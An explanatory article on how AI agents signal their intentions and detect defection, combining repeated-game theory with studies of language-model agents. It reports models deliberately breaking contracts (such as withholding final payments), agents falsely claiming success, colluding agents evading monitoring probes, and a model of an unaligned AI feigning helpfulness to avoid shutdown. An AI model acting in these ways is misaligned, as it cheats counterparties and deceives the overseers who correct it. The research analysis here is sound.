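# How AI agents can signal their intentions and detect defection in one another

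## What defection is and what one agent can see of another

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that does things on someone's behalf, such as placing orders, negotiating terms, or writing and running code. Agents that work for different people often have interests that only partly overlap. Two agents may both benefit from an agreement, but each may benefit more by breaking it while the other keeps it. Game theorists call it defection when an agent takes an action that benefits itself at the expense of the others in a joint arrangement. Researchers in this field study how agents can show one another what they intend, and how the agents, or someone watching them, can detect defection.

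Suppose two purchasing agents, A and B, buy surgical gloves for different hospitals from a supplier that has 100 crates a week. They agree to order 50 each. In the third week, A orders 50 and receives 30.

B may have ordered 70 because its hospital wanted a reserve. That is defection, because B chose the order, could have done otherwise and knew what the agreement required. But B may instead have made an error, ordering 50, running into a timeout and sending the order again without noticing that both went through. B may have been unable to comply because its hospital had moved to a purchasing system that only accepts lots of 70. Or B may sincerely believe that the agreement covers only routine orders, and not 20 crates for an emergency ward. The supplier may also have lost 20 crates in its own warehouse while B did nothing unusual. A's loss is the same in every case, but the sensible reply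 depends on the cause. Retaliation can serve a purpose if B cheated, but it is useless or harmful if B's order form has a bug.

If A suspects that B over-ordered, it has three separate problems to solve. It has to find out whether B did. Then it has to convince the supplier or other buyers, who know that A would gain by blaming B. Even if they believe A, B has no reason to stop unless it faces some consequence.

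### Cheating, failing and disagreeing

Language-model agents break agreements for several of these reasons, and researchers have begun to measure how common each reason is. Sajja and Zimmermann, with Max Kleiman-Weiner and Tan Zhi-Xuan, built ContractSim (*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, 2026), a simulation in which a customer and a supplier carry out a catering contract over eleven weeks while prices move, ingredients spoil and deliveries go missing. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each played both roles against a scripted partner that keeps the contract until it sees a breach. As customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment once it had all the goods. As suppliers, the three models broke it first in 16% to 42% of games.

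A preliminary analysis of the agents' written reasoning, done with the help of a language model, classified 93.6% of customer breaches as deliberate but only 55.6% of supplier breaches. The gap is plausible because a customer only has to pay, while a supplier has to plan purchases under uncertainty and can get the plan wrong. Stock can also spoil, so even a supplier acting in good faith will sometimes breach. The scripted supplier, which aims to comply with at least 95% probability, breached in 2.8% of games.

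Researchers can also test whether a breach was a choice by changing the circumstances and seeing whether it goes away. Sajja and Zimmermann made the contracts easier to fulfil, and the models broke them about as often as before. When the instructions forbade defection or mentioned institutional incentives such as repeated dealings, breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games. Both results suggest that the models could have complied but chose not to. This is slightly at odds with the analysis of the agents' reasoning, in which 44% of supplier breaches were not classed as deliberate, and nobody has yet reconciled the two.

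Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, separated unwillingness from inability more directly, by having software do half of the task. Ten copies of a model each held information that the others needed. Sharing cost nothing, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result. When software answered all requests truthfully and the agents only had to ask and submit, o3 reached 95%, so it was able to do the work. When software did the asking and the agents only had to answer, it reached 15%. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, reaching 86% when it only had to answer and 26% when it had to ask and submit. The automation itself seems to change how agents respond, since o3-mini did far worse with automated requests (17%) than when it made its own (50%). The models also date from 2025.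 And o3's withholding was not defection in the strict sense, because o3 gained nothing by it. Still, the experiment shows that an observer cannot tell from a poor joint result alone whether the agents were unwilling or unable to cooperate.

Honest disagreement is harder to test for, because sometimes there is no fact about whether an agent defected. Sajja and Zimmermann treat a contract as a set of permitted ways for both sides to act, and call it incomplete when it leaves the right course open or when events make its terms impossible to meet. The glove agreement is incomplete about emergencies, so "B defected" is neither true nor false until A and B settle what the agreement covers. Disputes like this should be common, since the models in ContractSim rarely included clauses for events such as shortages unless prompted to.

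Outside the laboratory, nobody can rerun a week with half of the work automated to check whether an agent's failure was an honest mistake. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real incidents gathered from public sources, instructs its classifier to assume ordinary error when in doubt. It says the line between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals is blurred, but expects error to become a less plausible explanation for some behaviours as models improve. For example, if an agent can plan a supply chain, its misreading of "50 each" is less likely to be an honest mistake.

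### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the temptation to defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models with the payoffs below, where each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 points by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore gains one point by defecting whatever B does. The same is true for B, so two agents that reason this way end up with 1 each when they could have had 2. A social dilemma is any situation in which each agent gains by defecting but all are worse off if all defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a two-player game is a prisoner's dilemma if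 a lone defector gets the most, followed by each player under mutual cooperation, then each player under mutual defection, then a lone cooperator. With these payoffs, A and B also can't do better by taking turns defecting, since that would average 1.5 points a round each, less than the 2 from steady cooperation.

Tewolde and colleagues found that all six models they tested defected throughout when they played such games once. Agents that meet again have more to lose. Let δ, the discount factor, be a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a point in the next round is worth today. It can stand for impatience, or for the probability that there will be a next round; John Nash pointed out in the early 1950s that the two are equivalent. Steady cooperation is then worth

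$$2 + 2\delta + 2\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{2}{1-\delta}$$

With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 20 points to each agent, and steady defection is worth 10. If A defects, it gains one extra point today. But if B notices and stops cooperating from the next round on, A loses a point in every later round, a loss worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 points today. How high δ has to be to sustain cooperation therefore depends on how well each agent can see what the other did.

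For software agents, δ mainly reflects how likely the same two parties are to deal again, rather than how patient they are, and an operator can replace an agent or switch suppliers overnight. δ also drops to zero in a last round that both sides can foresee, which is why Tewolde and colleagues use a biased coin flip to decide when their repeated games end. GPT-5.6 Sol's habit of withholding the final payment fits this, because by then the customer had nothing left to receive.

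### Perfect, public and private monitoring

Game theorists use "monitoring" for what players learn about each other's moves. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) covers the three standard cases in one experiment, in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.9. Under perfect monitoring, each player saw what the other had done. In the other two treatments, each move produced a signal that was right with probability 0.9. Both players saw both signals under public monitoring, while under private monitoring each saw only the signal about the other's move.

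In the glove market, monitoring would be perfect if both agents could see an accurate order book. It would be public if the supplier posted a weekly summary that sometimes contained mistakes, because A and B would see the same mistakes. It would be private if each agent saw only its own delivery.

Whether monitoring is public or private affects how players interpret retaliation after a false alarm. If two players both cooperate and each signal has an error rate of 0.1, the chance that both signals are right is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so nearly one round in five produces a false alarm. Under public monitoring, B sees the false signal that it defected, knows that A has seen it too, and can expect A's response. Under private monitoring, B doesn't see the signal, so if A retaliates, the attack looks unprovoked. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, traces the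 mathematical difficulty of such games to this lack of shared information, and gives secret price-cutting and goods of uncertain quality as examples.

An agent can see everything another agent does and still not know why. In ContractSim, both sides see every payment and delivery, so both can see a breach. But only the supplier sees its stock, costs and spoilage, so when a delivery is short, the customer has to guess the reason.

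Security researchers use "monitoring" differently, to mean an overseer that reads a system's messages, logs or internal states and raises an alarm. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. Their overseer is not a player in the game, and it may see things that the players can't.

### Four sources of information

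Any observer's information about an agent comes from what the agent says, its visible actions and their results, checkable evidence about its code or execution, or its internal state. For each source, it is useful to ask who would have to cheat to falsify the information.

An agent completely controls its own statements. It can write "I ordered 50" whether or not it did, and if nobody can check the claim, it is cheap talk. A false statement need not be a lie. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that agents frequently reported achieving goals that they had not achieved. In one of its cases, agents tried to resist manipulation by asking a possibly hijacked account to confirm that it had not been hijacked, so they were checking one statement against another from the same source. Apologies are also statements. *From Apology to Action* (2026), a study of language-model agents in the prisoner's dilemma,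 separates the wording of an apology from the move that follows it, because only the move shows whether the agent has gone back to cooperating.

**Actions and outcomes.** B chooses what to order, but A sees only as much of the order as the supplier reveals. B can hide an action by ordering through a second account, or pass it off as bad luck by blaming spoilage. It can also act only to mislead A, as some traders in financial markets do when they place orders to mislead others, a tactic known as spoofing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Wang and Wellman in which spoofers could evade improved detectors, but only by making their spoofing less effective. Faking an action tends to require a sacrifice, which is the basis for the idea of a costly signal, one that is worth sending for a cooperative agent but not for a cheat.

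**Evidence about code and execution** includes signed logs and attestation, which is a cryptographically signed statement, usually from hardware, of which program is running. An honest agent has good reason to want this evidence. Hammond and colleagues cite the economist George Akerlof's used-car market, where the owner of a sound car would gladly prove its condition, but the buyer cannot take the owner's word and the sale may fall through. Because software consists of machine-readable code, an AI agent could in principle open itself to inspection in a way that no car dealer can, although Hammond and colleagues add that many of the results on this kind of transparency remain theoretical. The operator and whoever holds the signing keys control the evidence. B's operator is B's hospital, which benefits from the extra gloves. The hospital could obtain an honest attestation for one program and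 place orders through another, or edit a log before anyone signs it. Even a genuine attestation only identifies the program, and does not establish what a language model will do in a week when gloves run short.

**Internal state.** A model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, to produce each word, and many models also write out their reasoning before they act. The written reasoning partly resembles a statement because the model composes it, whereas the activations are not addressed to anyone. The developer shapes the activations through training, and whoever hosts the model decides who may see them, which normally excludes a business rival. A host could hand over readings from a different run, and a developer could in principle train a model until its readings looked innocent. Genuine readings can also mislead. Rose and colleagues trained activation probes, small classifiers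 that read activations, on agents instructed to collude, and found that the probes worked only partly on agents that had come to collude unprompted. They also cite Das and colleagues, who found that when colluding agents know that someone is monitoring them, probes still rank them as more suspicious than other agents, but a detector with a fixed alarm threshold can miss many more of them.

### Why collusion belongs to the subject

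A third hospital that finds the week's gloves already gone may object to the agreement between A and B, and so may the supplier, which could have had a better price from two competing bidders. Collusion is coordination by a subgroup of agents against the interests of the other agents or of the people they serve. Hammond and colleagues add that it is usually secret. Colluding agents keep their agreements with each other at everyone else's expense, unlike an agent that defects, which takes from its partners, or one that errs, which doesn't intend to take from anyone.

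Colluders, though, face a social dilemma among themselves, because each member of a price-fixing ring would profit by quietly undercutting the rest. The economist George Stigler pointed out in 1964 that firms that want to collude cannot see one another's secret discounts, so they must rely on private monitoring. Real cartels have tried to overcome this by sharing information. Aoyagi and colleagues cite research by Harrington and Skrzypacz on the citric acid, lysine and vitamin cartels, whose members went to great lengths to share their sales figures with each other. Aoyagi (2005) cites antitrust cases against trade associations, where rival firms met to exchange information.

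A better way for agents to check on each other will therefore help anyone with an agreement to protect, good or bad. Collusion is harder for outsiders to detect, because members of a successful ring have no reason to complain and may never put their arrangement into words. In one environment that Rose and colleagues examined, agents colluded without being told to, and they spelled out the coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Who receives a signal therefore matters a great deal. If the glove supplier sends its order book only to A and B, they can use it to check that each is keeping to their deal. Sending a copy to the third hospital as well would at least let it see where the gloves went.

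## Theory of cooperation when actions are seen only through noisy signals

A buyer that receives 30 crates instead of 50 has some evidence about its partner's order, but the supplier's warehouse may have caused the shortfall. Game theorists have worked out how much cooperation is possible under this kind of uncertainty. Most of their results concern trigger strategies, in which an agent cooperates until it sees something that looks like defection and then punishes.

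### Permanent punishment, with and without noise

Suppose first that A and B see each other's orders exactly, and that each cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that defects gets 3 today and 1 in every later week, so cooperation is worthwhile if

$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \ge 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

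Hoang, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks*, give the general threshold as the gain from defecting divided by the gap between the defector's payoff and the punishment payoff. Here that is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 1/2. Above the threshold, the two strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

Now suppose neither agent sees the other's orders, and the supplier only announces each week whether it ran short. It announces a shortage with probability p if both agents cooperate, and with a higher probability q if one over-orders. Both agents cooperate until the first announced shortage and defect forever after.

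Let W = 1/(1 − δ) be the value of mutual defection forever, and V the value of the arrangement while it lasts. This week pays 2, and next week the arrangement either continues or collapses:

$$V = 2 + \delta\,[(1-p)V + pW].$$

Since W = 1 + δW, subtracting gives the amount that the agents stand to lose in a collapse:

$$V - W = \frac{1}{1-\delta(1-p)}.$$

An agent that defects once gains 1 point today and raises the probability of collapse from p to q. That costs it δ(q − p)(V − W), and it will cooperate if the cost is at least 1. Rearranged, the condition is

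$$\delta(1+q-2p) \ge 1.$$

If the notice is never wrong (p = 0, q = 1), this reduces to δ ≥ 1/2 again. Multiplying V by 1 − δ turns it into an average per week:

$$(1-\delta)V = 1 + \frac{1-\delta}{1-\delta(1-p)}.$$

If δ = 0.9 and a notice appears in 10% of honest weeks and 70% of weeks with a defection, the left side of the condition is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, so cooperation holds. But cooperation is worth only about 1.53 a week instead of 2, because a false alarm eventually ends it for good. The chance of 20 honest weeks passing without a false alarm is only 12%.

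With a worse notice, where p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, the left side is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and cooperation fails. More patience wouldn't help, because the left side stays below 0.9 for any δ below 1. However patient the agents are, this strategy can work only if a shortage notice is more than twice as likely after a defection as after honest play.

### Forgiveness, deterrence and price wars

In the first case, the punishment is harsher than it needs to be. A defector gains 1 point and expects to lose 2.84. Suppose that A and B instead defect for K weeks after a shortage notice and then start again. The condition for cooperation becomes

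$$\delta(1-\delta^K)(q-2p) \ge 1-\delta.$$

With δ = 0.9, p = 0.1 and q = 0.7, the results are:

| Weeks of punishment | Expected loss from defecting (must be at least 1) | Average payoff if both comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 1.63 |
| Forever | 2.84 | 1.53 |

A punishment of one or two weeks would be easier on honest agents, but it would be too short to keep them honest. Three weeks is the shortest punishment that deters defection, and it recovers more than half of what permanent punishment wastes. With the worse notice, where q is below 2p, no length of punishment deters defection.

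Some of the loss is unavoidable as long as each punishment hurts both agents. A defection raises the probability of a notice by only q − p, so each notice must lower an agent's future payoffs by at least 1/(q − p) to cancel the gain of 1 from defecting. Notices also arrive with probability p in weeks when both agents cooperate, so the average payoff can't exceed 2 − p/(q − p), or 1.83 here. This limit doesn't depend on how patient the agents are, so only a better signal can raise it.

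Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model a cartel sustained by temporary punishment. The firms agree to limit output to keep the price up, but no firm can see what another produces. They all see the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces but also if demand is weak. They therefore agree that if the price drops below a set trigger, every firm will spend T − 1 periods producing what it would without an agreement, and then resume collusion. Their formula for the value of membership has the same form as the calculation behind the table, with p replaced by the probability that the price falls below the trigger.

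In equilibrium no firm ever overproduces, because the threat of a price war deters them all. Each firm can therefore infer that a low price reflects weak demand rather than cheating. It still joins the price war, because it would lose money if it held back output while the others raised theirs. And if the cartel excused low prices, its members could overproduce without being punished.

Economists often took recurring price wars as a sign of failed attempts at collusion. Green and Porter reject that inference because price wars also occur in their model when the cartel is working, and they propose testing for collusion by looking for alternating high and low prices in market data. A person who reads the logs of two AI agents faces the same problem, because a period of retaliation is not evidence that either agent defected. It also follows that an agent can be too forgiving. If A excuses every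 shortage because B is probably innocent, A will be right about B until B notices that over-ordering has no consequences and starts doing it.

The model assumes that firms sell identical goods and choose only how much to produce, so they can't single out a suspect. It doesn't apply where sales are few and publicly announced, since firms would then see cheating directly. It also implies that a well-designed cartel should aim for slightly less than the full monopoly profit, because each member then has less to gain by breaking the agreement and the cartel needs fewer or shorter price wars.

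Engineers have used similar strategies to get radio devices to relay one another's data. In their survey of that work, Hoang and colleagues distinguish errors of perception, where an agent misreads what its partner did, from errors of implementation, where an agent does something it didn't intend. B's order that went through twice after a timeout was an error of implementation. One remedy is generosity, or letting some apparent defections go unpunished. If A and B used a shared random number to ignore the same seven out of nine shortage notices, and defected forever after any other, they would average 1.83, the most that the formula above allows. Another remedy is contrition, where an agent that has defected by accident accepts its punishment without retaliating. B can do this after a double order if it notices the mistake, but not after A has misread an honest order, because B then has no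 mistake of its own to notice.

Both agents have to suffer in these schemes because a shortage notice doesn't show who caused the shortage. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) makes this point for games with only two public signals, where nobody can attribute a deviation to a particular player. If the supplier published a noisy figure for each buyer, the agents could agree that a buyer with a suspicious figure gives up some crates to the other, which would transfer value instead of destroying it.

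### Why private signals are harder

Now suppose there is no notice and each agent sees only its own delivery, which correctly indicates the partner's order with probability 0.9. Each agent plans to cooperate until it gets a short delivery and then to defect forever. In the first week, A's delivery is short.

A knows that B's plan was to cooperate in week one, so it concludes that the shortage was noise. If errors in the two deliveries are independent, the shortage also tells A nothing about what B received. A therefore expects B to cooperate next week with probability 0.9, the same as after a full delivery. Since cooperating was the right choice after a full delivery, it still is, and A has no reason to punish. But if A never punishes, B gains by over-ordering and has no reason to follow the plan.

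With a public notice, A would have had a reason to punish, because it would have known that B had read the same notice and was about to defect. Correlated errors would also help, because if one flooded warehouse tends to cut both deliveries, a short delivery to A suggests that B got one too. A and B could also make their private signals public by reporting them to each other, if both tell the truth.

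Without such help, an agent in principle has to keep estimating what its partner has seen, what the partner thinks it has seen, and so on, and the calculation grows every round. Economists avoided this by looking for belief-free equilibria, in which each agent's strategy is a best response whatever the other has seen so far. *Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors* (Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues, 2016) describes the leading example, devised by Ely and Välimäki. An agent is in either a rewarding state, where it cooperates, or a punishing state, where it defects. After a bad signal, a rewarding agent switches to punishing with a certain probability, and after a good signal, a punishing agent switches back with a certain probability.

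The agents choose these probabilities so that the partner earns the same in the long run whether it cooperates or defects. With the payoffs used here, δ = 0.9 and signals that are right 90% of the time, both probabilities are 18.5%, so each agent ignores about four out of five bad signals. B is willing to cooperate if the risk of triggering punishment cancels its gain from over-ordering. For the same reason, it is willing to punish when its strategy calls for it, which solves the problem that A faced after its short delivery. Two agents that start in the rewarding state average 1.875 points a week. Under Iwasaki and colleagues' condition, δ must be at least 0.625 at this accuracy, and no δ is high enough if signals are right 75% of the time or less.

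This result depends on each agent being indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so an agent loses nothing by defecting. The right probabilities also depend on the discount factor δ. At δ = 0.95 they fall to 8.8%, and an agent still using 18.5% would punish too often to keep its partner indifferent. Software agents from different developers are unlikely to know each other's discount factors to within a few percent. Public trigger strategies are more robust because they give players strict incentives. As *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* points out, players with strict incentives need to know only that the others are patient enough, not exactly how patient they are.

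More dealings between the same two parties can help, because they generate more signals. Iwasaki and colleagues study two firms that meet in several markets at once. They find a strategy that, if there are enough markets, earns more per market than playing Ely and Välimäki's strategy separately in each one. However, the gain from defecting must be modest, and the two-market version never works when that gain is as large as in the glove example.

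### What the folk theorems promise

Under a folk theorem, any outcome that gives each player more than it could secure alone can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018) write in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* that such theorems hold in almost all models of repeated games. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved the standard one for sufficiently rich public signals in 1994, and Sugaya proved one for private signals in 2011.

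So cooperation is still possible in principle under private monitoring. But "patient enough" can mean δ very close to 1, and Iwasaki and colleagues set the private-signal theorem aside for their purposes because its strategies are excessively complicated and need almost complete patience. The theorems also show only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, as are many outcomes in between, and the theorems don't determine which one a given pair of agents will reach.

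### Large groups

The standard theorems also fix the number of players before letting patience grow. That matters for software agents, since a market could contain thousands of them. Pai and colleagues prove that cooperation collapses when there are so many players that no single action visibly changes the signal. They borrow a measure from the study of data privacy. A signal is (ε, γ)-differentially private if, for any event E and any change by one player from action profile a to a′,

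$$P(E \mid a) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(E \mid a') + \gamma.$$

When ε and γ are small, an observer can learn very little from the signal about any one player. This protects a defector from detection just as it protects the privacy of a person in a medical database.

The proof is short. Scale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. A player that departs from its strategy once can be punished only through what others do after seeing the signal, and the signal's distribution has barely moved, so the player's expected future payoff falls by at most ε + γ. The future carries weight δ and the present 1 − δ. In any equilibrium in which players act on the public signals, it follows that no player is ever passing up an immediate gain larger than

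$$\eta = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}(\varepsilon+\gamma).$$

For example, suppose a supplier with n buyers publishes ten randomly chosen orders each week, with the buyers' names. A buyer's order appears with probability 10/n, which makes the signal (0, 10/n)-differentially private. At δ = 0.9, η is 90/n. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, a player gains 1/3 by defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. If every buyer faces that temptation, and learns no more from its own results than from the published sample, cooperation is impossible with more than 270 buyers. The supplier could make cooperation possible again by publishing more orders, in proportion to the number of buyers.

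Pai and colleagues prove a similar result for private signals. They also apply the theorem to Green and Porter's market and conclude that collusion may be impossible among many firms. Anonymity therefore undermines large cartels as well as large honest agreements.

*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) begins with a group of any size in which a perfectly accurate signal shows only whether anyone defected. That one bit per round is enough to sustain cooperation, because any defection would be detected. But independent mistakes can make cooperation fail as the group grows. Suppose that each agent over-orders by accident in 5% of weeks, that any excess order triggers permanent punishment of everyone, and that the stakes are the same as in the two-agent game. With two agents, p is 0.0975 and cooperation is easy. At δ = 0.9, the scheme works for at most 11 agents. With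 14, it fails for any δ, because someone over-orders by accident in more than half of all weeks, so a deliberate defection adds too little to the risk of punishment to deter it.

Sugaya and Wolitzky show that even a more tolerant form of collective punishment, such as punishing everyone only when many have slipped, can support cooperation in a large group only if 1/(1 − δ) is exponentially large relative to the number of players. Random audits of individuals do far better and come close to the theoretical best for a given amount of information, though the information needed still grows roughly in proportion to the size of the group. Sugaya and Wolitzky's example is Quebec's maple syrup federation, which organises more than 7,000 producers. It monitors each member's sales and can impound the syrup of those who break its rules, rather than relying on their fear of a price war.

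Targeted penalties require that agents can recognise one another from one round to the next. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020), players meet at random and anonymously, and some may always take the same action. Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is then impossible, under a mild condition on how many such players there are likely to be. An agent that always over-orders because of a bug would be such a player, so a market of disposable, unnamed agents may have trouble cooperating even if most of them would like to.

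### Judging a partner by one's own rewards

The strategies so far assume that the agents know the payoffs and the error rates. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, tried to do without either assumption. They trained small neural networks from scratch by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn rewards. Their agents based their choices only on their own rewards, not on their partner's actions.

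Training produced a selfish policy for each game by giving each network only its own reward, and a cooperative policy by giving each the sum of both players' rewards. Before judging a partner, the agent simulated many games between two cooperators and many between a cooperator and a defector, and set a threshold between the rewards a cooperator earned in the two cases. During the real game, it cooperated while its total reward was above the threshold and played selfishly otherwise.

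A high threshold catches defectors quickly but produces false positives, in which the agent turns on a cooperative partner that has been unlucky. A lower threshold reduces these errors but misses some defectors. For one of the games, Peysakhovich and Lerer set the threshold near the 10th percentile of the outcomes two cooperators would get. They also proved that, in the long run, the agent settles into full cooperation with a cooperator, and that a partner that keeps the agent's rewards below the threshold earns no more than it would under mutual defection. The proof assumes that average rewards converge over time regardless of the game's starting state. The result doesn't cover a partner willing to give up some of its own rewards to harm the agent.

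In the first test, a game called Fishery, two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point, but they mature as they swim to the other side and are then worth 3, so a cooperative agent leaves them for its partner. The reward-watching agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

The researchers next compared their method with an earlier one, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which tracks the partner's actions and estimates how much the partner stands to gain from each. They used a version of the video game Pong in which a player that scores gains 1 point and its opponent loses 2, so both do best by never scoring. They then tried a "risky" version in which the opponent lost 20 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so the average loss was still 2.

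| | Pong: watches rewards | Pong: watches actions | Risky Pong: watches rewards | Risky Pong: watches actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score against a copy of itself | 0 | −1.6 | −0.2 | −3.6 |
| Score against a defector, relative to defecting too | −4.6 | −5.2 | −12.2 | −3.1 |
| What a partner gains by cooperating with it instead of defecting | 3.3 | 2.6 | −5.7 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong the simpler method did as well as the more demanding action-watching method. In risky Pong it failed over games of 1,000 steps, and the partner did better by defecting. The agent lost nothing at the time from most of the defector's points, so its total looked normal until a large loss arrived, when too little of the game was left for it to respond. The action-watching method was unaffected because it judged each shot by the agent's expected loss.

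Bad luck can also make a cooperative partner look like a defector. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe an experiment by Cushman and colleagues in which one person chooses between two dice to divide some money, one that usually gives an even split and one that usually doesn't. An agent that watches only its rewards would misjudge a partner that chose the first die but got an unlucky roll. People made a milder version of this mistake, relying heavily on the roll even though they could see which die was chosen. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that agents would have to combine evidence about outcomes with evidence about intentions.

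The method is now mainly of historical interest. Language-model agents, such as those that Tewolde and colleagues test, arrive already trained and usually have no simulator for practising a business relationship thousands of times before it starts. But the theory of agents that learn by trial and error has advanced. In *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) prove that several common learning methods can settle on almost any outcome that the folk theorem allows under perfect monitoring, and they extend the analysis to noisy signals. The learners need no agreement or instruction to cooperate or collude, but they must start close enough to the equilibrium, and any departure from it must strictly lower the departing agent's payoff. This second condition excludes the belief-free strategies that work by keeping agents indifferent.

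## Theory of messages and reports from agents that can lie

A and B could report their deliveries to each other every week and announce what they plan to order. But either may do better by lying, and the other knows it.

### Promises that cost nothing

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma once, and B first sends the message "I will cooperate". A's cooperation gains B 2 points whether B plans to cooperate (2 points instead of 0) or defect (3 instead of 1). B will therefore send whichever message makes A most likely to cooperate, whatever B plans to do, so A learns nothing about B's plan from the message. Even if A knew the promise was true, A would still prefer to defect, because defecting against a cooperator earns 3 points instead of 2.

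B's promise is cheap talk, since B loses nothing by making it and it binds nobody. Wolitzky (2024) notes in the course slides *Lecture 4* that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores all messages and the speaker has no reason to make them informative. If the listener has two possible actions and the speaker always prefers the same one, as B does, no message is informative in any equilibrium.

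Cheap talk works much better when interests overlap. If the supplier's website jams when A and B order on the same day, and both only want to avoid that, A can believe B's message "I will order on Tuesday", because B would hurt itself by lying.

Most business relationships fall between these two cases. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models these intermediate relationships. A speaker who knows some fact sends a message to a listener, who then takes an action that affects both. In equilibrium, the speaker divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth falls in.

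For example, suppose B needs between 0 and 100 crates, with every amount equally likely, and only B knows how many. The supplier wants to send exactly what B needs, while B wants 10 crates more than that. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the difference between the shipment and the amount it wants. B can't credibly state an exact figure, because if the supplier believed it, B would add 10. But B can credibly say whether its need is "low", meaning below 30, or "high". The supplier then sends the average need for that range, which is 15 or 65. If B needs exactly 30 crates, it wants 40, which is 25 away from both shipments, so either message is equally good for it. B prefers 15 if it needs less than 30 and 65 if it needs more, so it never gains by lying.

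If B wanted only 5 crates more than it needed, it could credibly say which of three ranges its need fell in. If it wanted at least 25 more, nothing it said would be informative. A vague answer may therefore be the most precise one the listener could believe. With these preferences, as Wolitzky points out, both sides prefer the more informative equilibrium, so B would be better off if it could make itself unable to exaggerate.

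One way to do that is to use evidence that nobody can fake. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure at the other. In verifiable disclosure, which Grossman and Milgrom analysed in 1981, agents can withhold information but can't lie, so silence becomes informative. Say A knows that B has an unforgeable log showing an order of between 50 and 100 crates. If B shows nothing, A might guess 75. But if B had ordered fewer than 75, it would have shown the log to lower A's guess, so A should guess higher. The same reasoning applies to each higher guess, until A concludes that B ordered 100. The argument fails if B can plausibly say that it never kept a log.

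Between the two ends, an agent can lie but pays a price for it. The parties to an agreement can set that price themselves.

### Making a promise expensive to break

Actions can be as uninformative as words if an agent gives up too little by taking them. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) describes an AI system that has a 50% chance of being aligned with a human's preferences. The system chooses whether to help people, and the human, who sees only that choice, decides whether to shut it down. An unaligned system loses 1 point by helping and gains 1 by not helping. Either type gains 10 points if it stays on and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. An unaligned system therefore gives up 2 points by helping, but is 20 points better off if this keeps it from being shut down. So it helps, just as an aligned system does, and the human leaves the system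 on without learning whether it is aligned.

Ward and colleagues count this as an incentive to deceive, because the system affects the human's decision only through what the human infers about its type, and the human would decide differently if they could see the type directly. Their definition doesn't mention beliefs or intentions, so researchers can apply it to software without first deciding whether software has any.

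Helping would distinguish the two types if the unaligned system lost more than 20 points by doing it and the aligned system lost fewer than 20. The economist Michael Spence introduced the idea of a costly signal in 1973, with education as his example. If studying is harder for less able workers, a degree can prove ability even if the course teaches nothing useful, because a less able worker wouldn't find it worth the effort.

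Agents can create a similar difference in cost with a forfeitable bond. Let B deposit F points with a third party before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. B loses the deposit with probability q if it defects and with probability p if it cooperates, since the evidence is noisy. If A cooperates, B does at least as well by cooperating if

$$2 - pF \ge 3 - qF, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad F \ge \frac{1}{q-p}.$$

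The condition is the same if A defects, because B's temptation is 1 point in both cases. With q = 0.7 and p = 0.1, the bond must be at least 1.67 points. An honest agent forfeits the bond one time in ten, so it loses 0.17 points on average.

The best collective punishment for a public shortage notice causes the same loss, leaving honest agents with an average of 1.83. But a bond works even in a single encounter or in the last round of a long relationship, such as the final catering payment that GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld in ContractSim.

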